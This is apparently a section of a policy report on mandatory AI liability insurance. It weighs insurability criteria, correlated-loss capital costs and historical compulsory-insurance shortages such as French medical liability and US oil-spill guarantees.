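Quotes and limits show what insurers sell today, while insurance theory offers a test of whether a risk suits private insurance at all. Baruch Berliner, a Swiss Re actuary, set out the test's nine criteria in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI. It rates each criterion as posing minimal challenges, posing some challenges, or violating insurability under traditional insurance models.

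| Criterion | Question | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses occur by chance? | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | Can insurers survive the worst case? | Violation: faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Is a typical loss bearable and predictable? | Violation: potentially high, with little history to go on |
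| Loss frequency | Are there enough losses to estimate a rate? | Little data now, enough expected in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Can insurers see what customers know? | Violation: insurers struggle to verify how firms manage the risk |
| Adequate premiums | Is there a price that insurers and buyers can both accept? | Uncertainty raises prices, which may shut out small firms |
| Coverage limits | Are the limits high enough for buyers? | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
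| Public policy | Does society accept the insurance? | Harmful or biased content may make some products unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Does the law allow and define the cover? | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS gives two different accounts of the result. One passage lists the three violated criteria as maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, with the other six at risk. Another replaces loss frequency with average loss and counts five criteria under strain and one without serious problems. The second passage is right about the violations, because Jia and colleagues name maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry in their own summary, and in the full report they expect losses to become frequent enough to measure.

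The ratings should not be used to decide whether a mandate is feasible. The Geneva Association calls them inherently subjective, and they treat all business uses of generative AI as one group. The association also finds conventional AI, which does narrow tasks such as classification, relatively insurable. On that basis, a sweeper with ordinary obstacle detection is a better candidate for a mandate than a general chatbot.

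Policy limits also make maximum loss less of an obstacle. An insurer that sells a $50 million limit can lose no more than $50 million on that policy, plus any legal costs it pays on top. But it cannot easily limit the number of policies that one faulty model might trigger.

The evidence on average loss mixes very different events. CSIS's examples include a CAD 812 refund for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. No insurer would price these as one risk. A mandate limited to one kind of harm, such as injuries caused by delivery robots, would give insurers a much narrower range of losses.

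Information asymmetry is harder to dismiss. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. Claims records do not yet make up for this lack of data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear.

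Making insurance compulsory would help with one part of this problem by bringing in safer firms, though it wouldn't help insurers tell them from riskier ones. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses and found more interest in cover among firms that use generative AI heavily or have already suffered serious failures. If buying is voluntary, insurers must therefore expect customers who are riskier than average.

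### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that compulsory cover for an AI system can work when the harm is familiar and the required sum is modest. California requires a company to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests or deploys driverless cars on public roads. The company can use insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance, so a permit does not mean that an insurer sold it a policy. However, the required sum is only a tenth of the largest limit on a specialist AI policy.

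The United Kingdom extended compulsory motor insurance to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. Faure and Li favour the same arrangement for AI generally. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly created a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and kept the insurer as the first to pay, although CSIS attributes strict manufacturer liability to it.

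Insurers can price the risk of driverless cars because they can count miles and claims. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. They found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that result, and two injury claims are too few to estimate the injury rate precisely.

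If an average injury claim cost $500,000, two claims over that distance would cost about 4 cents a mile, compared with about 51 cents at the human claim rate. An insurer that doubts the result could start near the human price and lower it as the miles accumulate. Insurers have no such benchmark for a model that writes software or answers medical questions.

The low requirement can also leave large losses only partly covered. If a faulty update led one company's cars to injure ten people, each with losses of $1 million, the required $5 million would cover half the total. Payment of the rest would depend on the company's other insurance and its assets.

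### Four indicators to track

A legislator considering an insurance mandate should collect the same figures every year, starting before the mandate takes effect. Any of these figures can be misleading if it is loosely defined.

| Indicator | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted limits | The highest limit in firm offers that match the law's wording | Using advertised maximums |
| Quoting insurers | Separate companies that would carry the risk, and their main reinsurers | Counting several brands with the same backer |
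| Declined applications | Firms that could not find cover from anyone | Counting refusals, when a firm may receive nine and still buy a policy |
| Exclusion filings | Filings, approvals and policies in force, each counted separately | Treating an approval as lost cover |

Asking companies whether they are insured would not work. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks, but many of those policies probably did not mention them.

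Before a mandate takes effect, the regulator could ask brokers to seek quotes for a few standard cases, such as a contractor with ten sweepers, a software company that supplies 1,000 contractors and a frontier developer. These figures would be rough, because insurers will not put much work into quotes for imaginary customers. Once the mandate applies, real renewals would give better figures.

The regulator should also record the premium per $1 million of cover. Suppose a firm pays $250,000 for a limit of $25 million, and a year later the insurer offers only $10 million for the same premium. The price per million has risen from $10,000 to $25,000, even though the premium is unchanged. If the law requires $25 million, the firm is also $15 million short and has to find another insurer.

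Exclusion filings are likely to change before other indicators, because insurers that need a regulator's approval must seek it before they can change a policy at renewal. The filings don't cover surplus lines insurers, which are largely free to change their wording without approval. The regulator would have to rely on brokers to report new exclusions in those insurers' quotes.

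## Tracing how cover can disappear while the duty remains

The price of a liability policy can rise more than fivefold, and the number of policies on sale can fall by 90%, even if the chance of an accident stays the same. Both depend on how much capital the insurer must hold, which depends largely on whether losses are likely to hit many of its policies at once.

### The price of a 10 million limit

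A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of the capital held against the policy limit. The investors who supply that capital want a return even in a year without claims.

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a limit of 10 million, and each policyholder has a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The expected annual loss, excluding expenses, is 100,000 per policy.

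If the losses are independent, the insurer expects one a year, and 1 million of capital per policy is ample. With 100 million of capital and 20 million of premiums, it could pay twelve total losses in one year, and the chance of more than twelve is below one in a billion. If investors want a 10% return, the capital costs 100,000 per policy and the premium is 200,000.

Suppose all 100 policyholders depend on the same AI model, and a single fault would cause all the losses together. Each policyholder's chance of a loss is still 1%, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes 1 billion, and its 120 million would pay 12% of the claims. To cover them all, it has to hold the full 10 million behind each policy, which costs 1 million a year, so the premium is 1.1 million.

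| How losses arrive | Capital per policy | Premium | Share of limit | Policies that 1 billion of capital supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 million | 200,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Partly together | 5 million | 600,000 | 6% | 200 |
| All together | 10 million | 1,100,000 | 11% | 100 |

Suppose an insurer with 1 billion of capital and 1,000 policies discovers that its losses would all occur together. Its capital can then support only 100 of those policies, so it must raise another 9 billion, cut its limits or turn away 900 customers. The same discovery can therefore cause a price spike or a withdrawal.

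Insurers mentioned prices of 6 to 10% of the limit to Trout. If the chance of a total loss were 1% and capital cost 10%, those prices would mean that insurers were holding capital worth 50 to 90% of the limit. They could also mean that insurers think the chance is well above 1%, and we can't tell from the prices alone which explanation is right.

Premiums for risks that strike together also rise more when investors demand a higher return. If investors demand 15% instead of 10%, the premium rises by 500,000 for the shared risk and by 50,000 for independent risks.

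### What makes insurers raise prices or leave

A large loss uses up capital, and the best-documented example is American general liability insurance in the mid-1980s. Cummins and Danzon (1997), in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, report that premiums grew by more than 70% a year in 1985 and 1986, after sharply higher losses had depleted insurers' capital. A mandate with a high limit depends on excess cover, which pays once the primary policy runs out. They cite a survey of large corporations in which the median price of excess cover rose 214%, compared with 54% for primary cover.

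Court rulings can raise the expected loss on policies insurers have already sold. The law professor Kenneth Abraham, in *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, describes decisions that made manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could have known about at the time of sale. Other courts awarded the cost of medical monitoring to people exposed to a hazard but not yet ill. Courts also interpreted policies, including their pollution exclusions, as covering events insurers had not meant to insure. An insurer can respond by charging more or rewriting the policy, but if it expects courts to override the new wording too, it can fully protect itself only by leaving the market.

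Retroactive liability is worse for insurers because they collected the premium before the liability existed. The US Superfund law made companies that had produced or transported hazardous waste liable for cleaning it up, regardless of fault and jointly with others. Abraham noted that an insurer would have to judge how toxic the other companies' waste was and whether those companies could pay their shares. He thought personal injury liability on the same terms would very likely be uninsurable. The retroactive listing in Parliament's 2020 resolution and the joint liability in the ARCH Act would give AI insurers similar problems.

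Claims that arrive decades later make the expected loss harder to estimate and tie up capital for longer. Cummins and Danzon put the average time to pay a general liability claim at around five years. If the insurer in the example must hold 1 million in capital against a policy for five years, the capital costs 500,000 instead of 100,000, before discounting. The 30-year claim period in Parliament's 2020 text could tie up some capital for much longer. Insurers can limit this exposure by covering only claims made during the policy year, but American insurers met serious opposition when they tried to introduce this type of policy for commercial liability in 1986.

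Insurers can reduce cover before anyone makes a large claim if they see new evidence of accumulation, the risk that one event will cause many claims at once. The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* notes that thousands of a provider's customers may use the same version of a model and share software libraries and cloud data centres. A brief outage that costs an insurer very little might show it how much its customers have in common. CSIS compares the resulting risk to that of terrorism or a pandemic and finds that no insurer has yet priced the AI risk credibly.

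Finally, reinsurers may refuse to renew. Suppose the insurer keeps 2 million of each 10 million limit and passes 8 million to reinsurers. If one event would cause a full-limit claim on every policy, 1 billion of capital supports 500 policies with reinsurance and 100 without it. In late 1984, European reinsurers cut back cover for American insurers, partly because they worried about American liability law. Abraham considers this a more probable cause of the crisis than the fall in interest rates. He estimates that the fall could have raised premiums by at most about 50%, even for claims that take six to eight years to pay.

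### Why new capital is slow to arrive

The insurance market has long alternated between "soft" periods, when cover is cheap and plentiful, and "hard" periods, when premiums jump and insurers cut back. High prices do attract investors, but only eventually. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, observes that these swings seemed to be growing and had become increasingly concentrated in liability insurance since the 1960s.

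One explanation is that insurers find it cheaper to keep past profits than to raise money from outside. Winter (1994), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, describes the cost of a "round trip", in which an insurer pays out its retained earnings and then raises the same sum by issuing shares. Because this is expensive, insurers keep spare capital in good years and sell less cover after bad ones. Prices then stay high while profits rebuild the capital.

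Cummins and Danzon identify another obstacle. Suppose an insurer has assets of 100 million but owes 130 million on old policies. If investors put in 30 million, the insurer could pay the old policyholders in full, but those policyholders would pay nothing extra in return. The investors would own a company worth nothing until it earned something on new business, so they would need to expect unusually good profits before investing. A newly founded insurer has no old debts, as Abraham notes, but it may face high entry costs in a small, specialised market.

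American insurers raised record amounts of new capital in 1985 and 1986. *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue, 1996) dates the crisis from late 1984 to mid-1986. That is a quick recovery for a capital market, but a firm whose policy expired each January would have had to renew twice during the crisis. Under an insurance mandate, failing to find cover either time would have forced it to stop operating.

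The preceding soft market probably made matters worse. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, examined why some insurers charged too little between 1980 and 1982. They measured how fast each insurer's premiums had grown and how far it later had to raise its estimate of claims, a sign that it had underpriced. Both were generally higher at insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers, a practice that could hide underpricing. They were generally lower at mutuals, and inexperience did not explain the pattern.

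Harrington and Danzon conclude that weak incentives to stay solvent caused the low prices. An insurer with little capital has little to lose if claims exceed premiums, so it is judgment-proof like the firms it insures. Their theory also suggests that sounder insurers may cut prices to keep their customers. *"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) presents evidence of excessive price-cutting before later crises in insurance for doctors.

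Trout points out that insurers entering a competitive new market may underprice to win customers and gather claims data. Cheap AI cover is therefore weak evidence that supply will last. A legislature that bases its required coverage limit on what these insurers offer may be doing so when supply is at its peak.

### A shortage of capital or a change of mind

Evidence from the 1980s favours the theory that insurers raise premiums mainly because they expect more claims, at least for general liability insurance. Under the rival capital-shortage theory, premiums would be unusually high relative to expected claims when insurers are short of capital.

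Cummins and Danzon found that the markup of premiums over expected claims in 1985 and 1986 was only slightly higher than in normal years. Higher expected losses, a recovery from unusually low markups and changes in interest rates explained most of the increase in premiums. According to their review, Winter's own tests supported the shortage theory before 1980 but not during the crisis. Tests by the economist Anne Gron supported it for cover such as fire insurance, where insurers pay claims quickly, but not for general liability. Cummins and Danzon's data on individual insurers even suggest that prices, measured against expected claims, fell after the losses. In their model, this can happen because buyers will pay less for cover from a financially weakened insurer.

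The theories can be combined. *Great (and Not So Great) Expectations* models buyers and insurers who both revise their expectations about losses and interest rates, so demand and supply shift together. Abraham thinks insurers lost confidence in their forecasts and added a charge for unpredictability. He admits this can't be verified without "psychoanalyzing" the people who set the rates.

For months during 1986, day-care centres, nurse-midwives and bars in some states could not buy liability insurance at any price. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* argues that the shortage theory explains much about such crises but not why insurers ration cover. A study of malpractice insurance by Danzon and two colleagues, summarised in Brookings' *The Insurance Industry in America*, tentatively found that shocks to insurers' capital had not contributed to premium increases but had led some insurers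 to leave the market. A regulator that watches only premiums could miss such exits.

Why insurers withdraw affects how long a mandate might be impossible to meet. A shortage of capital should ease as profits and new investors replace the lost capital. A changed view of the risk may last until the law, the technology or the evidence changes. The current AI exclusions look more like a changed view of the risk, since insurers adopted them without first suffering an AI loss big enough to deplete their capital.

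### How insurers priced four unfamiliar risks

Trout reviews four catastrophic risks to see whether insurers can price risks they have little experience with. His main measure is the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums), which insurers usually aim to keep between 40 and 60%.

| Risk | What insurers had anticipated | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Large attacks, with many exclusions and low limits | Stable premiums after the 2017 attacks, then a sharp rise after 2020 |
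| Pandemics | Life insurers had modelled extra deaths, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns | Life insurers coped, and business interruption insurers took heavy losses |
| Nuclear accidents | A serious accident, from the start | No cover at first, then stable and profitable cover from a pool |
| Terrorism | Little, and most commercial policies included it at no extra charge | Exclusions and very high prices after September 2001 |

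Cyber insurance held up well apart from the pandemic years. The failed CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports showed no substantial increase in premiums. Among the insurers that write the most complex cyber policies, only the worst-performing 5% paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017, and those insurers typically recovered within a year or two.

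The worst failure was in terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or sharply raised the price of covering it, and they cut back other cover too. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing "known unknowns", which they recognise but cannot measure precisely, but fail on "unknown unknowns", which they have not considered at all. He therefore wants a mandate to require insurers to search systematically for new threats. That is sensible, but the two kinds of risk are easier to tell apart after a disaster than before one. Information about both terrorism and pandemics was available, but many insurers did not use it. American insurers did not react much to earlier terrorist attacks that had cost hundreds of millions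 of dollars, and other branches of the industry ignored pandemics while life insurers were modelling them.

The successes also depended on limits and, in cyber insurance, on exclusions. Nuclear insurers have kept a growing share of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests they are confident in their prices. Yet the maximum cover they offer, adjusted for inflation, has not risen substantially since 1957. The record therefore provides little evidence of how insurers would price a policy under Trout's narrow mandate, which would require a high limit and forbid many of the usual exclusions.

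### What compulsion does to the price

When insurance is voluntary, some customers stop buying as the price rises, which limits the increase. Under a mandate, firms have to keep buying, so the price can rise until they have no profit left.

Suppose 100 firms each buy the 10 million policy at 200,000, and a shock leaves insurers with enough capital for only 60 policies. If buying is voluntary, the price rises until 40 firms go without, say at 400,000. Under a mandate, a firm can stop buying only by closing, so it may pay up to its whole profit. If the 40 least profitable firms earn up to 2 million a year before insurance, the price must rise to about 2 million before all of them close, and the remaining 60 firms pay it too.

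The higher price helps insurers rebuild their capital. In the model in *Insurance supply with capacity constraints and endogenous insolvency risk* (Cagle and Harrington, 1995), prices rise after a loss when demand does not respond to price, but not by enough to restore all the lost capital. They rise less when customers buy less cover as prices go up.

A mandate also changes who is insured. *Negative Effects* argues that requiring frontier developers to insure would bring in firms that had gone without cover because they had few assets to protect or could not afford it. Suppose 100 insured firms have an expected loss of 100,000 each, and the mandate adds 50 with an expected loss of 400,000 each. The average expected loss doubles to 200,000. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, each original firm's premium rises from 200,000 to 300,000, even if the capital needed per policy stays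 the same.

Jia and colleagues' survey suggests the opposite for ordinary businesses: riskier firms were keener to insure. Both may be right, because a mandate worsens the pool if the uninsured firms are mostly judgment-proof and improves it if they are mostly cautious users who see little need for cover. A legislature could find out which is true by comparing the two groups before it imposes the duty.

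Compulsory cover may also increase claims. The memo notes that plaintiffs and their lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, and that courts may recognise new duties more readily when insurance will spread the cost. More injured people would receive compensation, but insurers would face more weak claims. Evidence is mixed on whether jurors award more when they know the defendant is insured.

Legislators who force firms to buy something are likely to face pressure to control its price. Viscusi (2004), in *Tort Reform and Insurance Markets*, finds that regulation already makes insurance prices substantially rigid. Price control is especially risky when many policyholders suffer losses at once. In 99 years out of 100, the regulator would see the insurer in the example collect 1.1 million per policy and pay no claims. If the regulator therefore capped the premium at 500,000, the insurer would have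 400,000 left after expected losses. That is a 4% return on 10 million of capital, and investors want 10%. The insurer would then withdraw, although the law would still require firms to hold the policy.

### How compulsion can increase supply

A mandate also gives insurers reasons to enter the market. They can spread the cost of studying a risk across more customers, and they know those customers will still need cover next year. If studying it costs 5 million, each customer's share is 100,000 with 50 customers and 10,000 with 500. Claims data also accumulate faster. If each customer has a 1% chance of a loss per year, then on average 50 customers produce one loss every two years and 500 produce five a year.

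Trout adds that compulsion protects an insurer from losing customers by being "too successful" at preventing losses, because a customer that has become safer cannot drop its cover. In a voluntary market, careful firms may also leave when riskier ones push up the average premium, and their departure raises it again. The duty to insure keeps careful firms in the pool, although at some cost to them.

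American hazardous-waste law deliberately relied on this effect. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* (1987) describes the requirement that waste handlers prove they could pay for damage as a "demand-pull" strategy, under which firms that could not show they were able to self-insure had to buy insurance. But the same body of law imposed the retroactive and joint liability that Abraham thought made insurers so wary, and guaranteed customers give an insurer little reason to offer cover if it cannot estimate what it will owe.

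A larger pool makes cover cheaper only if losses are largely independent. If the insurer in the example grows from 100 policies to 400, random variation in losses partly cancels out and the capital needed per policy roughly halves, to 500,000. The premium falls from 200,000 to 150,000. But if one fault would hit every policyholder, the premium stays at 1.1 million and the total capital needed rises from 1 billion to 4 billion. Extending a mandate from frontier developers to every business that uses their models could therefore multiply the capital insurers need without making any policy cheaper.

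## Learning from compulsory schemes that lost their insurers

Legislators have dealt with shortages of compulsory cover before. French insurers stopped covering many surgeons and private clinics in 2002, just as Parliament made their insurance compulsory. The mutual insurers of most of the world's tankers refused to issue the guarantees that the United States demanded from 1994. American petrol stations struggled to insure their fuel tanks in the 1980s. British employers faced a price spike in 2002 but could still buy their compulsory policies, so their case shows the effects of a price spike without a withdrawal.

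### French clinics and a deadline of 1 January

The French law of 4 March 2002 required doctors in private practice, clinics, hospitals and makers of health products to insure against injuring patients. Anyone who did not insure risked a fine of EUR 45,000 and a ban on practising. Under the law, a doctor turned down by two insurers could apply to a rate-setting bureau, which would fix a premium and force an insurer to accept it. But the government had not yet set up the bureau when the insurers left.

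Insurers had begun to withdraw before the law. Foreign insurers such as ACE and St Paul had entered the French market from 1997 and pushed premiums down, according to *Décision n° 06-D-34 du 9 novembre 2006* (2006), a ruling by France's competition authority, the Conseil de la concurrence. They came to cover many high-risk specialists and about half of the private clinics, then pulled out in 2001 and 2002, suddenly leaving these customers without cover. French insurers also cut back. Between 1999 and 2003, AGF reduced the number of high-risk practitioners it covered from 1,800 to 460, and AXA from 1,387 to 611.

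Courts had been awarding patients more, investment returns had fallen, and reinsurance had become more expensive. Insurers also objected to how long they remained liable for claims. A 1990 ruling by France's highest civil court required the insurer that covered a doctor at the time of a mistake to pay claims made up to 30 years later. The March law gave patients ten years to claim, but the period started only when their condition had stabilised, which could be long after the treatment.

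Door (2002), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à la responsabilité civile médicale*, warned the National Assembly that more than half of private clinics might have no insurer on 1 January 2003. Private clinics then performed nearly 60% of France's surgery. Lorrain (2002), in the Senate's report of the same title, observed that requiring insurance was pointless if no insurer would cover the risk.

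Parliament passed the bill in the last working days of the year. The new law made the insurer at the time of the claim responsible, not the insurer at the time of the mistake. Each policy also had to cover claims made within five years after it ended, or ten years if the doctor had retired or died. After that, a public compensation office financed by the health insurance system would pay.

Suppose an obstetrician injures a baby in 2005 and retires in 2010. If the parents claim in 2008, the doctor's insurer for that year pays. If they claim in 2018, the doctor's last insurer pays. If they claim in 2023, the public office pays and cannot recover the money from the doctor.

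The law also made the public office pay for hospital infections that killed patients or left them more than 25% disabled. Insurers kept the far more numerous milder cases. The law suspended the penalties for being uninsured until the bureau existed, or until January 2004 at the latest. It also let large public hospitals apply for an exemption and pay claims from their own budgets. Insurers had quoted the hospital groups of Paris, Lyon and Marseille premiums three times as high as the compensation those groups had been paying.

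In 2003, a temporary pool of French insurers covered about 1,400 practitioners and 500 clinics and other establishments that had found no cover elsewhere. When the insurers announced that the pool would close at the end of the year, doctors turned to the bureau, which issued 1,308 decisions in 2003 and 599 in 2004. The number fell to 128 by 2008, according to a ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale, *Assurance responsabilité civile médicale*. Government inspectors Jeannet, Bayle and colleagues (2004) complained in *Conclusions du rapport d'enquête sur l'assurance de responsabilité civile médicale* that ordinary doctors had to use a procedure designed for exceptionally bad risks.

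Doctors and clinics bore the cost at first. Door expected premiums to triple for private clinics and rise by 30 to 40% for some specialists. From December 2006, the public health insurance system paid 55% to 66% of the premiums of surgeons and obstetricians who joined an accreditation scheme. In an example given to the Assemblée nationale, an obstetrician with a premium of EUR 18,000 received EUR 12,000 and paid the other EUR 6,000.

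### Tanker insurers that would not sign

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, shipowners must have a Coast Guard certificate showing that they can pay for clean-up and damages from oil spills, up to the limits set by law (Feldman and Fedel, 2003, *Shipowners equipped to navigate oil spill risk*).

Most shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The Coast Guard proposed in 1991 that a ship's pollution insurer should also act as guarantor, and its rule of 1 July 1994 kept that requirement almost unchanged, according to Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*. Spill victims can sue a guarantor directly, and the guarantor loses many of the defences that a club could raise against its own member. The clubs therefore refused to act as guarantors. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice sent to shipowners weeks before the deadline for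 tankers, confirmed that the club would not submit to direct claims.

The clubs continued to insure their members against spills, but they objected to the guarantee and would not sign it because it gave victims a direct claim against them.

New companies offered to provide it, but the supply was precarious. Two weeks before the 28 December 1994 deadline, one of the three main schemes collapsed. Garfield (1994) reports in *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* that shipowners could not or would not set aside the large sums needed to obtain the bank letters of credit that the scheme required. The scheme's promoters transferred the reinsurance they had arranged to a competitor, Shoreline.

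That left Shoreline and another new company, First Line, as the only realistic choices for owners that could neither insure themselves nor buy a surety bond, according to the UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998). The Coast Guard did not extend the old certificates for latecomers. The UK P&I Club reminded members in *Circular 2/95* (1995) that tankers in US waters after the deadline needed new evidence of financial responsibility.

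The market became less fragile only later. In November 1996 the managers of three clubs helped set up a new guarantor, SIGCo, which took over from First Line. Another club helped a further entrant, Arvak, according to the UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution Certification*.

Tankers continued to serve American ports and the guarantee requirement survived, but shipowners now had to buy a guarantee on top of their club cover. The Coast Guard could keep the requirement partly because it accepted several kinds of proof. The amount of the guarantee was also fixed, and the new guarantors could count on the clubs to pay most spill claims. Without that cover, the guarantors would have needed far more capital.

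### Fuel tanks and forty state funds

The US fuel tank rules required owners to show they could pay for cleaning up leaks and for harm to others, at a time when private insurance was scarce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staggered the deadlines by group, starting with the largest owners. It then postponed the deadline for the smallest owners, eventually to the end of 1993.

Most states created funds to pay for tank leaks. About 40 funds qualify as proof of financial responsibility, according to the guide *Financial Responsibility*, so owners in those states can comply without a private insurer. Washington State instead reinsures private insurers, which lets them charge tank owners less.

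The funds have outlasted the shortage by decades. *FY24 State Fund Reviews* (Khuong, 2025) puts their total payments at almost $11 billion and their annual revenue at about $710 million. Most are in good financial health. Private insurers have also returned. *EPA Urges UST Owners to Get Insured* (2021), from the convenience store trade body NACS, reports that many of them will cover even tanks more than 30 years old. This weakens the original case for the funds, though it does not prove that every owner could afford private cover.

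Motorists probably bear much of the cost. In Georgia, owners who join the state fund pay $0.0075 per gallon of fuel they buy, according to Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator. If the station passes on the whole fee, a driver who buys 15 gallons pays about 11 cents, a barely noticeable charge that is therefore easy to keep.

Like the flat fee that Michigan abandoned, it does not depend on the condition of the tanks. Most funds have a deductible and some admit only owners who meet technical standards, so careless owners face some consequences. But Michigan's experience suggests that the rescue led to more leaks in other states too.

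### British employers and a 40% rise

The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 requires British employers to insure against injury and illness among their staff. In 2002 insurers raised premiums sharply but mostly stayed in the market. Brightmine's *Safe, not sorry* reports that a government review estimated the average increase at 40%, with larger rises for small firms and for trades that insurers considered dangerous. The review found no broad failure of the market.

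Prices had not stabilised when the review ended. Hannen, in the trade magazine *Insurance Times*, reported a forecast that premiums would rise by a further 30% on average in 2004. A firm that had paid £10,000 before the first increase would pay £18,200 after both, even if its premium had stayed the same in 2003.

The government kept the duty to insure and tried to make the market work better. Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, shows that the first report, in June 2003, proposed to examine how much notice insurers gave before renewal and to encourage lower premiums for firms with good safety records. In the longer term, ministers would consider separating slow-developing diseases from accidents.

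Ministers made two concessions when the final report came out in December. They delayed by a year a plan to recover National Health Service treatment costs in injury claims, which would have made claims more expensive. They also reconsidered the duty to insure for 300,000 companies whose only employee is the owner, according to HRZone, and later exempted most of them. The exemption removed little protection, because the person at risk also controlled the company.

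Employers paid the higher premiums, and almost all seem to have stayed insured. HSE's *Survey of compliance with Employers' Liability Compulsory Insurance (ELCI) Act 1969*, a postal survey answered by 2,437 firms in the summer of 2003, found that fewer than 1% of very small, small or large firms lacked the cover. The true figure may be higher, since uninsured firms had a reason not to answer. The survey also could not reach firms that had already closed because of their premiums.

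### What stopped and what gave way

None of the four activities stopped altogether, but the authorities made very different concessions to keep them going.

| Scheme | What insurers did | What happened to the duty | How long repair took | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French medical liability | Left or cut high-risk customers | Penalties suspended, serious infections moved to a public office, insurers' exposure shortened | Nine months to a new law, about two more years until most doctors could find cover | Doctors, clinics and the health insurance system |
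| US oil spill guarantees | Kept insuring spills but refused to act as guarantors | Unchanged | Just under six months from the rule to the deadline, then two years to a stronger set of guarantors | Shipowners |
| US fuel tanks | Offered little pollution cover | Deadlines postponed, state funds accepted as proof | Several years, and most of the funds still operate | Tank owners and probably motorists |
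| UK employers' liability | Raised premiums but kept selling | Kept, with an exemption for most one-person companies | Premiums still rising two years later | Employers |

A duty to insure can reduce an activity without stopping it. By 2009, 61% of French obstetricians in private practice no longer delivered babies, and 50 private maternity units had closed in six years, according to doctors' and clinics' representatives quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des contrats sans trous mais plus chers*. Those representatives were campaigning for help with premiums, and insurance was not the only pressure. Jeannet and colleagues also found that the clinics' finances had clearly worsened. But a doctor facing a large premium has reason to give up deliveries and keep the rest of the practice, and an official who counts only closed practices would miss that change.

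Repairing the French market also took much longer than passing the legislation. *L'assurance en responsabilité civile médicale* (Bras, d'Autume and colleagues, 2007), an inspectors' report, concluded that the reforms had allowed the market to work normally again, but the report was itself a response to a new threat of withdrawal. The market remains concentrated, with four insurers collecting 80% of premiums in 2023. ACPR, the French insurance supervisor, warns that a sudden exit by foreign insurers, for whom the business is minor, could disrupt the market.

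Part of the French recovery depended on a company that French officials could not examine properly. Medical Insurance Company, founded in Ireland in 2002, covered nearly 4,000 practitioners in 2003 at premiums far below its competitors'. It refused to give Jeannet and colleagues detailed figures on its claims and reinsurers, and only Irish supervisors could judge whether it was solvent. By 2006 it had 40% of the market for high-risk doctors. Its low prices had an innocent explanation, because a new insurer has no old claims to pay. Even so, doctors were required to buy insurance, and a government desperate for insurers is badly placed to question a cheap newcomer.

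The British case supports treating a price spike differently from a withdrawal. Employers complained loudly but could still comply, so ministers had time to investigate and did not have to offer a subsidy or a public insurer. French ministers, by contrast, had to accept a solution before 1 January. Door criticised parts of the Senate's text but urged the National Assembly to pass it unamended, because the pool would not sign contracts until the law had passed.

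### Leaving as a way to bargain

Insurers can lose money on a compulsory line and still use their departure to get better terms. Both seem to have happened in France.

Insurers really were losing money. Le Sou médical, a specialist mutual, had run a deficit for three years. The Conseil de la concurrence found no evidence that insurers had organised the shortage or agreed on premiums. It reasoned that excessive prices would have attracted new insurers, but several had left and only the Irish company had entered the market. The insurance supervisor had also told the specialist mutuals that their premiums were too low.

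That reasoning deals with prices, but the insurers were also negotiating over the law. They agreed to join the pool only if Parliament tied coverage to the date of the claim. Several deputies called this blackmail. Door, who was asking them to vote for the bill, replied that the word could not be ruled out. Claude Evin, a former health minister, pointed out that the insurers had been preparing to leave before the March law, which they now blamed for their departure. AGF's account supports him, because it dates the first decision to withdraw to 1999 or 2000. Evin added that insurers had earlier pressed for a law to overturn a court ruling on children born with undetected disabilities, and they still left after getting it.

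ACE and St Paul had little reason to bluff, because they gave up their French medical business and did not stay to collect the benefits. But the French insurers that formed the pool stayed and bargained, offering cover in return for a shorter exposure.

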